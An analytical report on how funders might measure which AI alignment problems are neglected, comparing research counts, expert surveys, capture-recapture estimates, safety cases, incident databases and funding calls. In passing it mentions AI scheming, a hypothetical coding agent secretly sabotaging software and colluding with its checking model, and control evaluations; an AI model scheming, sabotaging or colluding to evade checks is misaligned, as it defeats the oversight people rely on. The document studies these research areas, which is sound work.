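Clustering can reveal a small topic if it is large enough to pass the thresholds, but even the best map can't show a problem that nobody has written about, because every group is made of papers. Measured coverage is therefore always 100%, as it was in the invented field without its list.

The arrangement of papers on a map may still suggest what is missing. A sparse region between two large groups of papers might mark a question that neither community has taken up. *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states* (2022) suggests that papers only weakly attached to a group may be the innovative ones and may help explain later shifts in a field.

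*Drift Inspector* offers some indirect evidence that isolated ideas sometimes attract followers later. About 42% of claims from 2025 fitted no group, compared with 31–34% of those from 2020 to 2022. If 42% of the older claims also fitted no group at first, roughly a fifth to a quarter of those have since joined one. Most have not, so an isolated paper is a poor guide to where a field will go, and an empty region is presumably a worse one.

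Thin regions may also come from the choice of language model. *Weakly Supervised Adaptation of Scientific Embeddings for Exploratory Literature Mapping* (2026) mapped the same papers twice with the same procedure, once with the original SPECTER model and once with an adapted version. The original produced a dense central mass with hardly any visible boundaries, while the adapted version produced clearly separate regions. A funder looking for gaps would have seen far more of them on the second map.

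A fairer test would map old papers and check whether the subjects that later grew began in regions with few papers. Research on scheming and on tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, grew from almost no papers at the three conferences. But the conferences had only 26 safety papers in 2020, so nearly every region of a map from that year would have had few papers, and a successful prediction would mean little.

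Comparing fields is more promising, because another field's literature can partly substitute for the missing list. ETO counts roughly 23,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating agents. The conference study found 45 papers on multi-agent safety. This difference is a reason to look for neglected questions about interacting AI agents, though someone would have to read the larger literature to learn how much of it is about cars and how much already deals with safety under another name.

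Another possible gap is real-world testing of AI systems with physical bodies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review found relatively little of it, whereas aviation engineers routinely test systems under operating conditions. This gap may matter a great deal for robots but hardly at all for language models. Comparisons with other fields can only point to problems that people in those fields have already faced. Nobody in an older field has had to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, so the older literature would not show which questions about such supervision are missing from alignment research.

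## How the measurements agree and differ

All six measurements of alignment research needed a substitute for a complete list of problems. The researchers' choice of substitute largely determined whether they could find a problem that nobody works on.

| Measurement | What they counted | What served as the problem list | Who chose it | Can it show a zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review, 2025 | Outputs for each agenda, agendas for each problem | About 70 agendas and 13 problems | Arb Research (agendas), Dalrymple (problems) | Yes for problems, hardly ever for agendas |
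| McAleese's tally | FTEs at safety organisations | 17 research categories | McAleese | No, because each category has at least one organisation |
| IAPS map | Safety papers from three companies | 11 safety approaches | Delaney and colleagues, from seven earlier agendas and taxonomies | Yes |
| Strauss study | Generative AI papers, divided among their authors | Eight safety categories and eight keyword searches | Strauss and colleagues | Yes, but none was empty |
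| IAPS survey | Experts' ratings, not work | 105 sub-areas | O'Brien and colleagues, after consulting about 15 experts | No, because a blank means too few raters |
| Maps built from text | Papers in each group | Groups of similar papers | An algorithm, using papers and settings that researchers chose | No, unless researchers set the categories in advance |

The lists are not independent. Delaney and colleagues consulted the paper by Anwar and colleagues when choosing their 11 approaches, and O'Brien and colleagues took most of their sub-areas from it. If both lists include a problem, that is weak evidence that a new list would include it. When the amounts of work agree, that is better evidence, because the researchers counted different things in different places.

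### One subject in six measurements

Multi-agent safety deals with risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between trading programs helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short time. Estimates of how much work the subject gets seem to conflict:

| Measurement | Period | Result | Share |
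|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS map | January 2022 to July 2024 | 0 of 80 papers | 0% |
| McAleese's tally | September 2025 | 11 of 629 FTEs | 1.7% |
| Conference papers sorted by a language model | 2019 to 2026 | 45 of 2,328 safety papers | 1.9% |
| Shallow Review | December 2024 to November 2025 | 24 of 772 outputs | 3.1% |
| Strauss study | January 2020 to March 2025 | No separate count | |
| IAPS survey | December 2024 to March 2025 | Six sub-areas, ranked 7th to 18th of 76 | |

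The 24 outputs belong to two agendas, one on theory and one on tools for aligning multiple AI systems. The total of 772 is the sum of the outputs listed for each of the 74 agendas that have a list, so it counts some outputs more than once.

Most of the difference between 0 and 24 comes from scope. Delaney and colleagues covered only three companies and missed three relevant papers involving Google DeepMind staff. Adding those papers would raise the share from zero to 3.6%, slightly above the Shallow Review's figure. However, looser rules would also have let in more papers on other subjects.

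Differences in date explain less. The Shallow Review covers a later year, but its list for Google DeepMind still has no title on the subject. It names the company as a funder of both multi-agent agendas, so a company can support this work without publishing it under its own name. Delaney and colleagues mention a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team at Google DeepMind that does not describe its work as safety work. A count that relies on safety labels could easily miss that team.

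Counting people instead of outputs makes less difference than it first appears. The Shallow Review estimates 10 FTEs for the theory agenda and 10 to 15 for the tools agenda. The total of 20 to 25 is about twice McAleese's estimate of 11, but it probably counts some people twice, because at least five researchers appear under both agendas. If the same people did all the work on both, the total would be 10 to 15, which is close to McAleese's estimate.

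The choice of category makes more difference. Of the 11 FTEs McAleese counts, eight are in Vincent Conitzer's research group and three are at Softmax, a company. The Shallow Review names Conitzer under both multi-agent agendas but puts Softmax under "Aligning what?", an agenda on alternatives to aligning one agent at a time. Adding that agenda's 13 outputs would raise the Shallow Review's share from 3.1% to 4.8%. Leaving Softmax out of McAleese's category would lower his share from 1.7% to 1.3%.

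Strauss and colleagues cannot settle the matter, because they put single-agent and multi-agent safety in one category and none of their keyword searches was about interactions. They regard "distributed and cooperating AI systems" as a growing source of risk. They worry that outside developers may build such systems without the safeguards that companies put in their own products, and they found hardly any published research on how often this happens.

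Multi-agent safety gets a small share of the work, somewhere between 1% and 5%, so the figure of zero is wrong for the field as a whole. Whether the subject is neglected also depends on how much work it deserves. The main evidence on that is the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which all six multi-agent sub-areas ranked 18th or higher. They averaged 4.4 for importance and 4.0 for tractability, compared with 3.9 and 3.5 for the seven interpretability sub-areas.

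At most seven experts rated each multi-agent sub-area, and probably much the same seven people rated all six. These experts had chosen the subject as their specialty. Some may also be people whose work the other studies counted, since Conitzer co-wrote one of the papers from which O'Brien and colleagues recruited their experts. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check for this kind of bias. If the raters had scored the top multi-agent sub-area half a point lower on both questions, it would have ranked about 33rd instead of 7th.

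The high ranks also depend on which sub-areas O'Brien and colleagues put in the multi-agent category. They have a separate category for cooperative AI, though Delaney and colleagues say researchers sometimes use that label for similar topics. Two of the three sub-areas in the cooperative AI category are about getting AI systems to cooperate through incentives, contracts and communication. They ranked 56th and 64th, with average importance ratings of 3.0 and 2.8. If the multi-agent category had included these two, its ranks would have ranged from 7th to 64th, and few readers would have noticed a pattern.

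A low share of research is not enough to show that a problem is neglected. Unlearning has 2.5% of the papers in the IAPS map and 2.3% of the outputs in the Shallow Review, about the same as multi-agent safety. But the survey's sub-area on targeted changes to a model's behaviour, which includes unlearning, ranked 67th, with an average of 3.0 for both importance and tractability. This evidence suggests that multi-agent safety is more neglected than unlearning. That is plausible, but it rests on the opinions of very few people.

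### How splitting a category makes it look neglected

The Shallow Review's section on interpretability has 14 agendas with 202 outputs in total, or 26% of the 772. Only the section on black-box methods is larger, with 222. But the 14 agendas vary widely:

| Agenda | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 |
| Other interpretability | 19 |
| Activation engineering | 15 |
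| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 14 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 13 |
| Data attribution | 12 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Model diffing | 9 |
| Human inductive biases | 6 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

Causal abstractions, which tests whether a neural network carries out a particular high-level procedure, accounts for 0.4% of all outputs. A funder would probably call it neglected based on that figure alone, but would think interpretability had plenty of researchers based only on the total for the whole interpretability section.

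Simple arithmetic explains most of the contrast. Suppose an area has *w* outputs out of a total of *W*, and a compiler splits it into *k* equal parts. Then

effort share of each part = (*w* ÷ *k*) ÷ *W* = (*w* ÷ *W*) ÷ *k*.

Splitting a subject into *k* equal parts divides its share by *k*, though the amount of research stays the same. Splitting interpretability into 14 equal parts would give each part 1.9% of all outputs. Causal abstractions has about a fifth of that, and only this remaining difference is evidence about the subject itself.

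Even that difference may not mean much. The Shallow Review estimates that 10 to 30 FTEs work on causal abstractions, the same range as for model diffing, which has three times as many outputs. The reverse engineering agenda also includes testing what a model's components cause and shares a named researcher with causal abstractions, so some of its 33 outputs might fit just as well there. The staff estimates are also rough. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave a range of 1 to 10 FTEs for one agenda, and a commenter who knew the work put the figure at 2.

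A compiler who calls every area with fewer than *t* outputs neglected can make any area qualify by splitting it into more than *w*/*t* equal parts, where *w* is the area's number of outputs. If *t* is five, multi-agent safety, with its 24 outputs, qualifies when split into five parts. Sparse coding qualifies when split into nine, and the whole interpretability section when split into 41.

Merging agendas has the opposite effect. The Shallow Review has separate agendas for tests of deception (13 outputs), tests of scheming (7), tests of whether models hide their abilities (9) and lie detectors (11). None of these is in the top 10, but combined into one agenda on deception, they would have up to 40 outputs and rank third, after red-teaming and sparse coding.

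No list is simply finer than another. The Shallow Review divides interpretability into 14 parts and the alignment of multiple AI systems into two. O'Brien and colleagues divide them into seven and six. This changes how the two subjects compare, even if the total work on each stays the same:

| Division | Outputs per part, interpretability | Outputs per part, multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 202 | 24 |
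| Shallow Review (14 and 2 parts) | 14.4 | 12 |
| IAPS survey (7 and 6 parts) | 28.9 | 4 |

A typical multi-agent agenda looks almost as busy as a typical interpretability agenda under the Shallow Review's divisions, but only about one-seventh as busy under the survey's. The two sources define interpretability slightly differently, so the last row is only an illustration.

Splitting a problem would do no harm if people divided its importance along with the work. Suppose a problem deserves 10% of all work and gets 6%. If a compiler splits it into four equal parts, each deserves 2.5% and gets 1.5%. Each part falls short by one percentage point, and the four shortfalls still add up to four points.

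The survey's ratings do not divide in this way. Someone who rates a whole subject 4 out of 5 for importance will probably not rate each quarter of it 1. Suppose a funder looked for important problems with little work by dividing each rating by the number of outputs. Splitting a subject into *k* equal parts would then multiply the result for each part by *k*. On this measure, multi-agent safety looks 9.5 times as neglected as interpretability if both are undivided, but only 1.4 times as neglected with the Shallow Review's divisions.

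### Why genes are different

Biologists could also split genes and count papers on each distinct protein sequence, which would make the average almost nine times lower. But the gene is already their usual unit, and two people who count papers on BRAF will be looking for the same thing.

Disagreements about the list of genes are also small, whereas the Shallow Review could list twice or half as many interpretability agendas without being obviously wrong.

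The way people divide alignment research depends on how much of it there is, unlike the way a genome is divided into genes. In an area with 200 papers, a compiler can see differences between methods, and readers will want subheadings. An area with five papers is likely to stay whole or end up under "other". The Shallow Review describes its section on model psychology as "a bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing". If busy areas usually get more subdivisions, the counts for each agenda will make the field look more evenly spread than it is.

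This also makes it difficult to say how concentrated alignment research is. The three largest of the Shallow Review's seven sections contain 79% of all outputs, while the three largest of its 74 agendas contain 17% of the same outputs. Isserlin and colleagues could track the top 50 kinases over several years because the list of kinases stayed the same, but nobody has yet tracked alignment research this way.

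### Findings that survive a change of categories

Four of the counts have categories similar enough to compare. The figures below are shares of each study's own total.

| Subject | IAPS map | McAleese's tally | Shallow Review | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24% | 19% | 26% | 28% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| AI control | 0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

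The high share for interpretability is the most consistent result. It appears in counts of papers, staff and mixed outputs, both at companies and in the wider field. Some of the agreement is luck, because moving Anthropic's staff to another category would lower McAleese's figure to 13%, though interpretability would still be one of the larger subjects.

Comparing two subjects directly avoids some of the disagreement about what belongs in the total. Interpretability has about 8 times as much work as multi-agent safety in the Shallow Review, 11 times as much in McAleese's tally and 15 times as much in the conference papers. Adding 500 people who train models to follow instructions would change every share in McAleese's tally but would leave this ratio at 11. The ratio still depends on how the two subjects are defined.

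Interpretability's large share of the work may conceal a shortage in checking and applying its methods. The survey's sub-area on finding features and circuits inside models ranked 60th, the lowest of the seven, and its raters disagreed strongly. Sparse coding and reverse engineering, its closest matches in the Shallow Review, have 77 of the 202 outputs. The sub-area on checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th. It has no exact match in the Shallow Review, but pragmatic interpretability, perhaps the nearest, has three outputs. However, many papers on checking methods could be in other agendas, and only seven or eight experts rated each sub-area.

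Agent foundations also has a small share wherever it can be identified. It has 2.9% of McAleese's FTEs, 1.3% of the Shallow Review's outputs, 0.6% of the 2025 papers in *Whose Safety?* and at most 2.5% of the papers in the IAPS map, which includes it under safety by design. But the Shallow Review's whole theory section has 8.4% of outputs, so the share is small only when the subject is defined narrowly. The survey gives little reason to consider agent foundations neglected, since two of the sub-areas closest to it, decision theory and embedded agency, ranked 53rd and 59th, with 10 or 11 raters each.

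AI control has a low share in all four counts, but this result is less stable because the IAPS and conference counts probably miss much of the work. The Shallow Review also separates control from monitoring models' written reasoning, which has 17 outputs. Together, the two would make up to 5.1% of the total.

How a study credits joint papers affects totals more than shares. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety papers with at least one company author, but 255 when they divided credit for each paper among its authors. Safety's share of all the companies' generative AI papers fell only from 18% to 17%. Funders can therefore worry less about this choice than about how a study defines its categories.

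### Findings that do not survive

Tests of AI systems account for 11% of the papers in the IAPS map, 16% of McAleese's FTEs and 24% of the Shallow Review's outputs. The Shallow Review counts red-teaming as testing, whereas the IAPS map puts defences against hostile inputs under robustness. Without red-teaming, the Shallow Review's figure would fall to 16%. McAleese's figure depends heavily on how he classified the UK AI Security Institute. These figures don't show whether tests get too little work, even though tests did well in the survey.

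The measurements differ even more for training models with human feedback, which can look crowded or neglected depending on the source. It belongs to the largest category in the IAPS map, with 39% of papers. The nearest agendas in the Shallow Review, on iterative alignment, have only 18 outputs, or 2.3% of the total, but the compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on them, far more than on any other agenda. McAleese has no category for it.

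Scalable oversight is just as hard to place. It accounts for 7% of the conference papers, but Delaney and colleagues group it with human feedback, and McAleese puts it under miscellaneous research. The survey lists only methods for it. A shortage of work on supervising systems more capable than people might not appear in any of these three sources.

Two studies report low counts of research on deployed systems. But Strauss and colleagues counted papers by subject, while *Whose Safety?* counted them by the evidence the papers used, so neither count confirms the other.

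Counts of zero are the least reliable. The IAPS map at first had zeros for unlearning, multi-agent safety and control, and the Shallow Review has a zero for plans too complex to understand. Each zero was a useful reason to look again, and in each case there turned out to be relevant work.

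## Ways to measure neglect without a complete list

A funder could look for unlisted alignment problems by estimating how many are missing, deriving a list from an argument about safety, or borrowing a list from outside alignment research. The funder could also ask what another grant would achieve instead of using a list.

### Estimating how many problems are missing

Ecologists can rarely count every animal in a population, so they catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group suggests what share of the population the ecologists marked the first time. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs and the number of articles on a subject.

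For alignment, two lists of problems could take the place of the two catches. Let *a* be the number of problems on the first list, *b* the number on the second, *m* the number on both and *N* the number of all problems. If the second compiler worked independently, the first list should contain about the same fraction of the second list as of all problems:

*m*/*b* ≈ *a*/*N*, so *N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

Suppose the lists have 40 and 30 problems and share 20. The first list contains two-thirds of the second, so it probably contains about two-thirds of all problems, which makes *N* about 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the lists name 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different problems, so about 10 are on neither.

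Alignment lists are rarely independent, because compilers borrow from one another. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, borrowed from Anwar and colleagues. Suppose that the second compiler in the example copied 10 problems from the first list. Those 10 don't show how complete the first list is. The first list contains 10 of the other 20, or half, so *N* is about 80 and about 30 problems are on neither list. Including the copied problems in the overlap would lower the estimate of missing problems by 20.

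The overlap can be too large even without copying, because some problems are easier to notice than others. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected lists of AI risks and sorted their contents into 24 subdomains. In the 2026 edition, the average list covered only eight of them. Some subjects appeared in over three-quarters of the lists, but risks from interactions between AI systems appeared in 7%.

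For example, suppose that eight of the 24 subdomains each have a 75% chance of being on any list and the other 16 each have a 12.5% chance. An average list then covers eight subdomains, as in the repository. Two such lists would share 4.75 subdomains on average (8 × 0.75² + 16 × 0.125²), so the formula would give about 13 (8 × 8 ÷ 4.75) when the true number is 24. The estimate completely leaves out any problem that nobody can yet put into words, because such a problem has no chance of being on any list.

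Differences in wording usually push the estimate the other way. If five of the 20 shared problems have such different names that nobody matches them, *m* falls to 15, *N* rises to 80, and the number of problems on neither list appears to be 25. People can also match different problems because they share a name, which makes the overlap too large. For example, Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on people.

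*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that the method usually assumes that nothing enters or leaves the population between samples. But researchers keep finding new alignment problems, and they may solve or drop old ones. If six problems on the second list arose after the first list came out, and researchers solved 10 of the first list's problems before the second came out, the original estimate of 60 is too high for both dates. Leaving out the six new problems gives 40 × 24 ÷ 20 = 48 for the earlier date, and leaving out the 10 solved ones gives 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45 for the later date.

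The Good-Turing estimate avoids the total and predicts only whether the next problem that someone names will be new:

chance that the next one is new ≈ problems named exactly once ÷ all namings.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves a limit on the error of this estimate that depends only on the number of observations. The estimate works even if there are infinitely many kinds of thing to observe, which suits a field with no fixed number of problems.

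O'Brien and colleagues could have applied this method to the 16 research directions their respondents added if they had reported how often each came up. Suppose respondents made 20 suggestions, naming 12 directions once and four twice. The chance that the next suggestion would be new is then 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, so the list is far from complete. If respondents instead made 40 suggestions, naming two directions once, four twice and 10 three times, the chance is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%.

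A related formula gives a minimum for the total. *STADS* (2018), which applies species estimates to software testing, uses the Chao2 estimator:

minimum total ≈ number found + *Q*₁² ÷ 2*Q*₂,

where *Q*₁ is the number of items that exactly one sample contained and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two contained. If each respondent is a sample, the first case gives 16 + 144 ÷ 8 = 34 directions, at least 18 of them still unnamed. The second gives 16.5, so hardly any are missing.

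These formulas also require independent samples, but respondents who have read the same surveys of the field will tend to suggest the same problems. Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of missing problems, not identify them. It could still help a funder decide whether to pay for a search for new problems or work with the existing list.

### Deriving problems from a safety argument

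A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from engineering, and *LITMUS* (2026) mentions recent templates for applying it to AI. The premises of a safety case could serve as a problem list, with each premise that lacks good support counted as an open problem.

A natural place to start is the two challenges that define the scope of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A system can cause this kind of harm only if it attempts a dangerous action and succeeds, so the two challenges together leave no gap. Dividing them into smaller challenges can introduce gaps.

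In a hypothetical safety case, a company wants to show that its AI coding agent will not secretly damage the company's software. The table matches four possible premises of this case with the nearest agendas in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

| Premise | Nearest agenda | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would reveal whether the agent could do the damage unnoticed | Tests of whether models hide their abilities | 9 |
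| The agent's written reasoning would reveal a plan to do damage | Monitoring written reasoning | 17 |
| Safeguards would stop an attempt in time | Control | 22 |
| A second model that checks the code would not collude with the agent | No separate agenda | Unknown |

Someone would have to read the work on control and on multi-agent safety to find out how much of it deals with collusion. But the argument at least gives a reason to check, which a count of agendas would not.

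A safety case can also help estimate how important a problem is. If the case needs every premise and the premises are independent, the chance that it holds is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the first three premises are each 90% likely and the fourth is 50% likely. The case then has a 36% chance of holding. Raising the fourth premise to 60% would increase this to 44%, while raising one of the others to 100% would increase it only to 41%. A ten-point increase therefore helps most on the weakest premise, regardless of how many papers have been written about it.

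In practice the premises are often linked, and someone has to estimate the probabilities. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), earlier work on safety cases discussed expert opinion and benchmark results as sources for these estimates, but not in depth.

The main weakness is that the list can be no more complete than the argument. If the company forgets that its two models might collude, the fourth premise disappears and the case looks stronger. A different argument produces different problems. A company might argue that its agent is too weak to do serious damage, which makes tests of ability the only important subject. That argument would fail when the company switched to a more capable agent, and it would then need research on the other premises, which might not exist yet. None of the six measurements of alignment research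 counted work by premise, so it is unclear how consistently two people would sort the same papers.

### Lists from incidents and risk registers

One advantage of incident records is that researchers did not choose what went wrong. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI systems that failed or caused harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorted the database's 869 incidents into the AI Risk Repository's seven domains and compared them with the 967 risks then in the repository. Five of the domains appear below.

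| Domain | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% |

Misinformation was twice as common among incidents as among the risks researchers identified, and Rao and colleagues conclude that experts have a blind spot there. The same reasoning would give alignment almost no weight, because AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for under 1% of the incidents (at most eight). Rao and colleagues do not rely on incident shares alone to judge importance, since harms that build up slowly across society take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. Like a list based on lawsuits, an incident database also omits catastrophes that have not happened yet.

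The figure for misalignment is also too small to measure well this way. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the incidents. In their test on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, though many of the disagreements were borderline cases. At the same rate, GPT-4o and human labelers would disagree on about 150 of the incidents, far more than the eight or fewer counted as misalignment.

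A search aimed at one kind of failure could find more cases of it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public transcripts for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They point out that laboratory tests can produce behaviour that might never occur in real use. Records of real cases could therefore help a funder choose among known problems, but a search for scheming will not find a different problem that nobody thought to look for.

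The AI Risk Repository is more useful for harms that have not happened. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, but 59 of the documents are journal articles, preprints or conference papers, so it mostly reflects what researchers already discuss. It also shares an author, Stephen Casper, with the paper by Anwar and colleagues.

For alignment, the larger difficulty is that the subdomains are too broad. One covers AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values, including reward hacking, goals that generalise wrongly, deception and power-seeking. A count by subdomain could show that fraud gets more work than misalignment, but not that reward hacking gets more than power-seeking.

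Researchers have used the repository to audit laws and policies. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents on AI. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rated how well each document covered each subdomain. A "good" rating required a clear description of specific measures, typically at least a paragraph long.

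| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

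Of the 24 subdomains, 23 (96%) appeared in at least one document, but only 18 (75%) had good coverage in at least 10. The low counts are probably more reliable than the high ones, because the MIT AI Risk Repository team found that the language model tended to report coverage wherever a document used governance language. After a pilot, the team warned in its *AI Governance Map* that the model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that result to be usable.

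A count of zero in US federal documents is weak evidence about how much research exists. The count of papers at three machine learning conferences included two on AI welfare.

Hung and colleagues also tried to compare coverage with need. They used experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that mention the sector.

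For fraud and scams, the typical expert rated finance as extremely vulnerable, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance. With an average rating of 5, the divergence would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. This score would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which no one would expect. Hung and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to rank sectors, and they note that their collection did not include general financial laws. Subtracting effort shares from importance ratings of alignment problems would have the same difficulty, because a rating of 5 does not measure the share of work a problem deserves.

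An audit of safety tests comes closer to alignment research. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks with a list of risks. Nine of them mainly test multi-agent safety, but all nine use closed test environments with restricted tools, and only two score safety and usefulness together. The audit also found no benchmark for whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long conversation to save space. This finding is unusually helpful because it identifies a specific test that someone could build. There may still be research on the problem that has not produced a benchmark.

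Regulations can also supply a list. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matches benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that companies must evaluate under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Code, this list is incomplete.

### Asking what another grant would buy

A funder could estimate directly what more money would achieve, without a list. Rejected proposals provide some evidence, because they describe work that a larger budget could have paid for.

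Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 10. In one area, the funder supports 10 projects and the best rejected proposal scores 8. In another, the funder supports two and the best rejected proposal scores 4. If the scores are reliable, the next grant should go to the first area, even though counting grants would favor the second.

Published figures are not detailed enough for this comparison. The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 full applications and funded 60. More money would have bought a good deal of research if the 41 rejected at the last stage were nearly as good as the 60, but little if reviewers found serious faults in them. The institute's earlier grants for protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks went to 20 of more than 300 applicants, according to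 its *Strengthening AI resilience*, but that success rate is just as hard to interpret.

Money may not be the main constraint. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with substantially more available depending on the quality of the applications. This suggests the funder expected to run out of good proposals before it ran out of money. In an area like that, training researchers might achieve more than adding to the grant budget.

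It also matters whether the research would have happened anyway. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an obvious reason to claim this, so a funder could check by contacting rejected applicants a year or two later and asking whether they did the research anyway. If most did, the funder's grants in that area were probably paying for work that someone else would have funded.

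The greatest weakness of this approach is that it covers only proposals that somebody wrote. An area with no applicants has no rejected proposals, so the approach can't show whether the problem is unimportant or nobody knows how to start on it. Making it easier to apply would help a little. Open Philanthropy announced that it would first ask for a 300-word expression of interest, which takes far less work than a full proposal. But people still tend to propose what they think a funder wants, based on the call for applications.

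### Funding calls in place of a target list

NIH could name 313 eligible proteins, chosen largely for their low publication counts. An alignment funder can instead publish a list of subjects chosen for their expected value. Open Philanthropy's guide to its request for proposals, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. Stars mark the funder's favourites, and daggers mark areas where a proposal would have to be exceptionally good. The funder wrote the list with its technical advisors and did not present it as complete.

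Some starred areas already have a lot of research. One starred area, "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", is the search for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. It overlaps with red-teaming, which had more outputs than any other agenda in the *Shallow Review*. But Open Philanthropy would fund only work on cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, because it expected hallucinations and honest mistakes to become rarer as developers made models more capable. It particularly wanted cases in which nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. A funder can therefore identify a gap within a crowded area by describing the missing work precisely, while a count of outputs for the whole area would not reveal it.

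The Alignment Project's two challenges are much broader. Their breadth makes it easier to propose work on a problem the funder never thought of, but also lets more ordinary machine learning research qualify. A funder that wants both advantages could publish a list with strict conditions and set aside some money for proposals outside it.

Funding calls also change too often to serve as a fixed list from year to year. In February 2026, the UK government expected a second round of the Alignment Project. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

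Once money depends on a category, applicants have a reason to describe their existing work in its terms. A biologist who studies the kinase BRAF cannot call it a different protein to qualify for a grant, but an alignment researcher can often choose among several honest descriptions of one project. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that if people define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, projects on present harms automatically lose priority, which gives researchers a reason to connect those projects to catastrophe.

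Relabelling could make a funder's next count misleading. In the *Shallow Review*, causal abstractions had three outputs and sparse coding had 44. Suppose a funder reserves money for causal abstractions, and researchers relabel five sparse coding projects to qualify. Causal abstractions would rise by 167%, to eight outputs, while sparse coding would fall by only 11%. The funder would think the shortage was easing, although nobody had changed what they were working on. Relabelling distorts the counts of small categories most, and those are the categories a funder looking for neglect would choose.

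There seems to be no good evidence on how often alignment researchers do this. A new label can also reflect a real change of direction, which funders often want. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" its subjects, and reported that many researchers had already switched to safety.

Relabelling is harder when a funder sets conditions on a project's content. To qualify under Open Philanthropy's unlearning heading, researchers had to test whether an adversary with full access to the model could recover the removed information. Control proposals had to include one team to build safeguards, another to attack them, and tasks in which a malicious model could do harm. An applicant could not meet these conditions by retitling an old project, though someone already running such experiments could still be paid for work they had planned anyway.

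For the next count, a funder could choose classifiers who don't know which categories had reserved money and have them classify the finished projects by their methods and results. The classifiers would also need to reclassify some of the applicants' earlier papers by the same rules, because a project in the same category as its author's previous work probably isn't new effort on a neglected problem.
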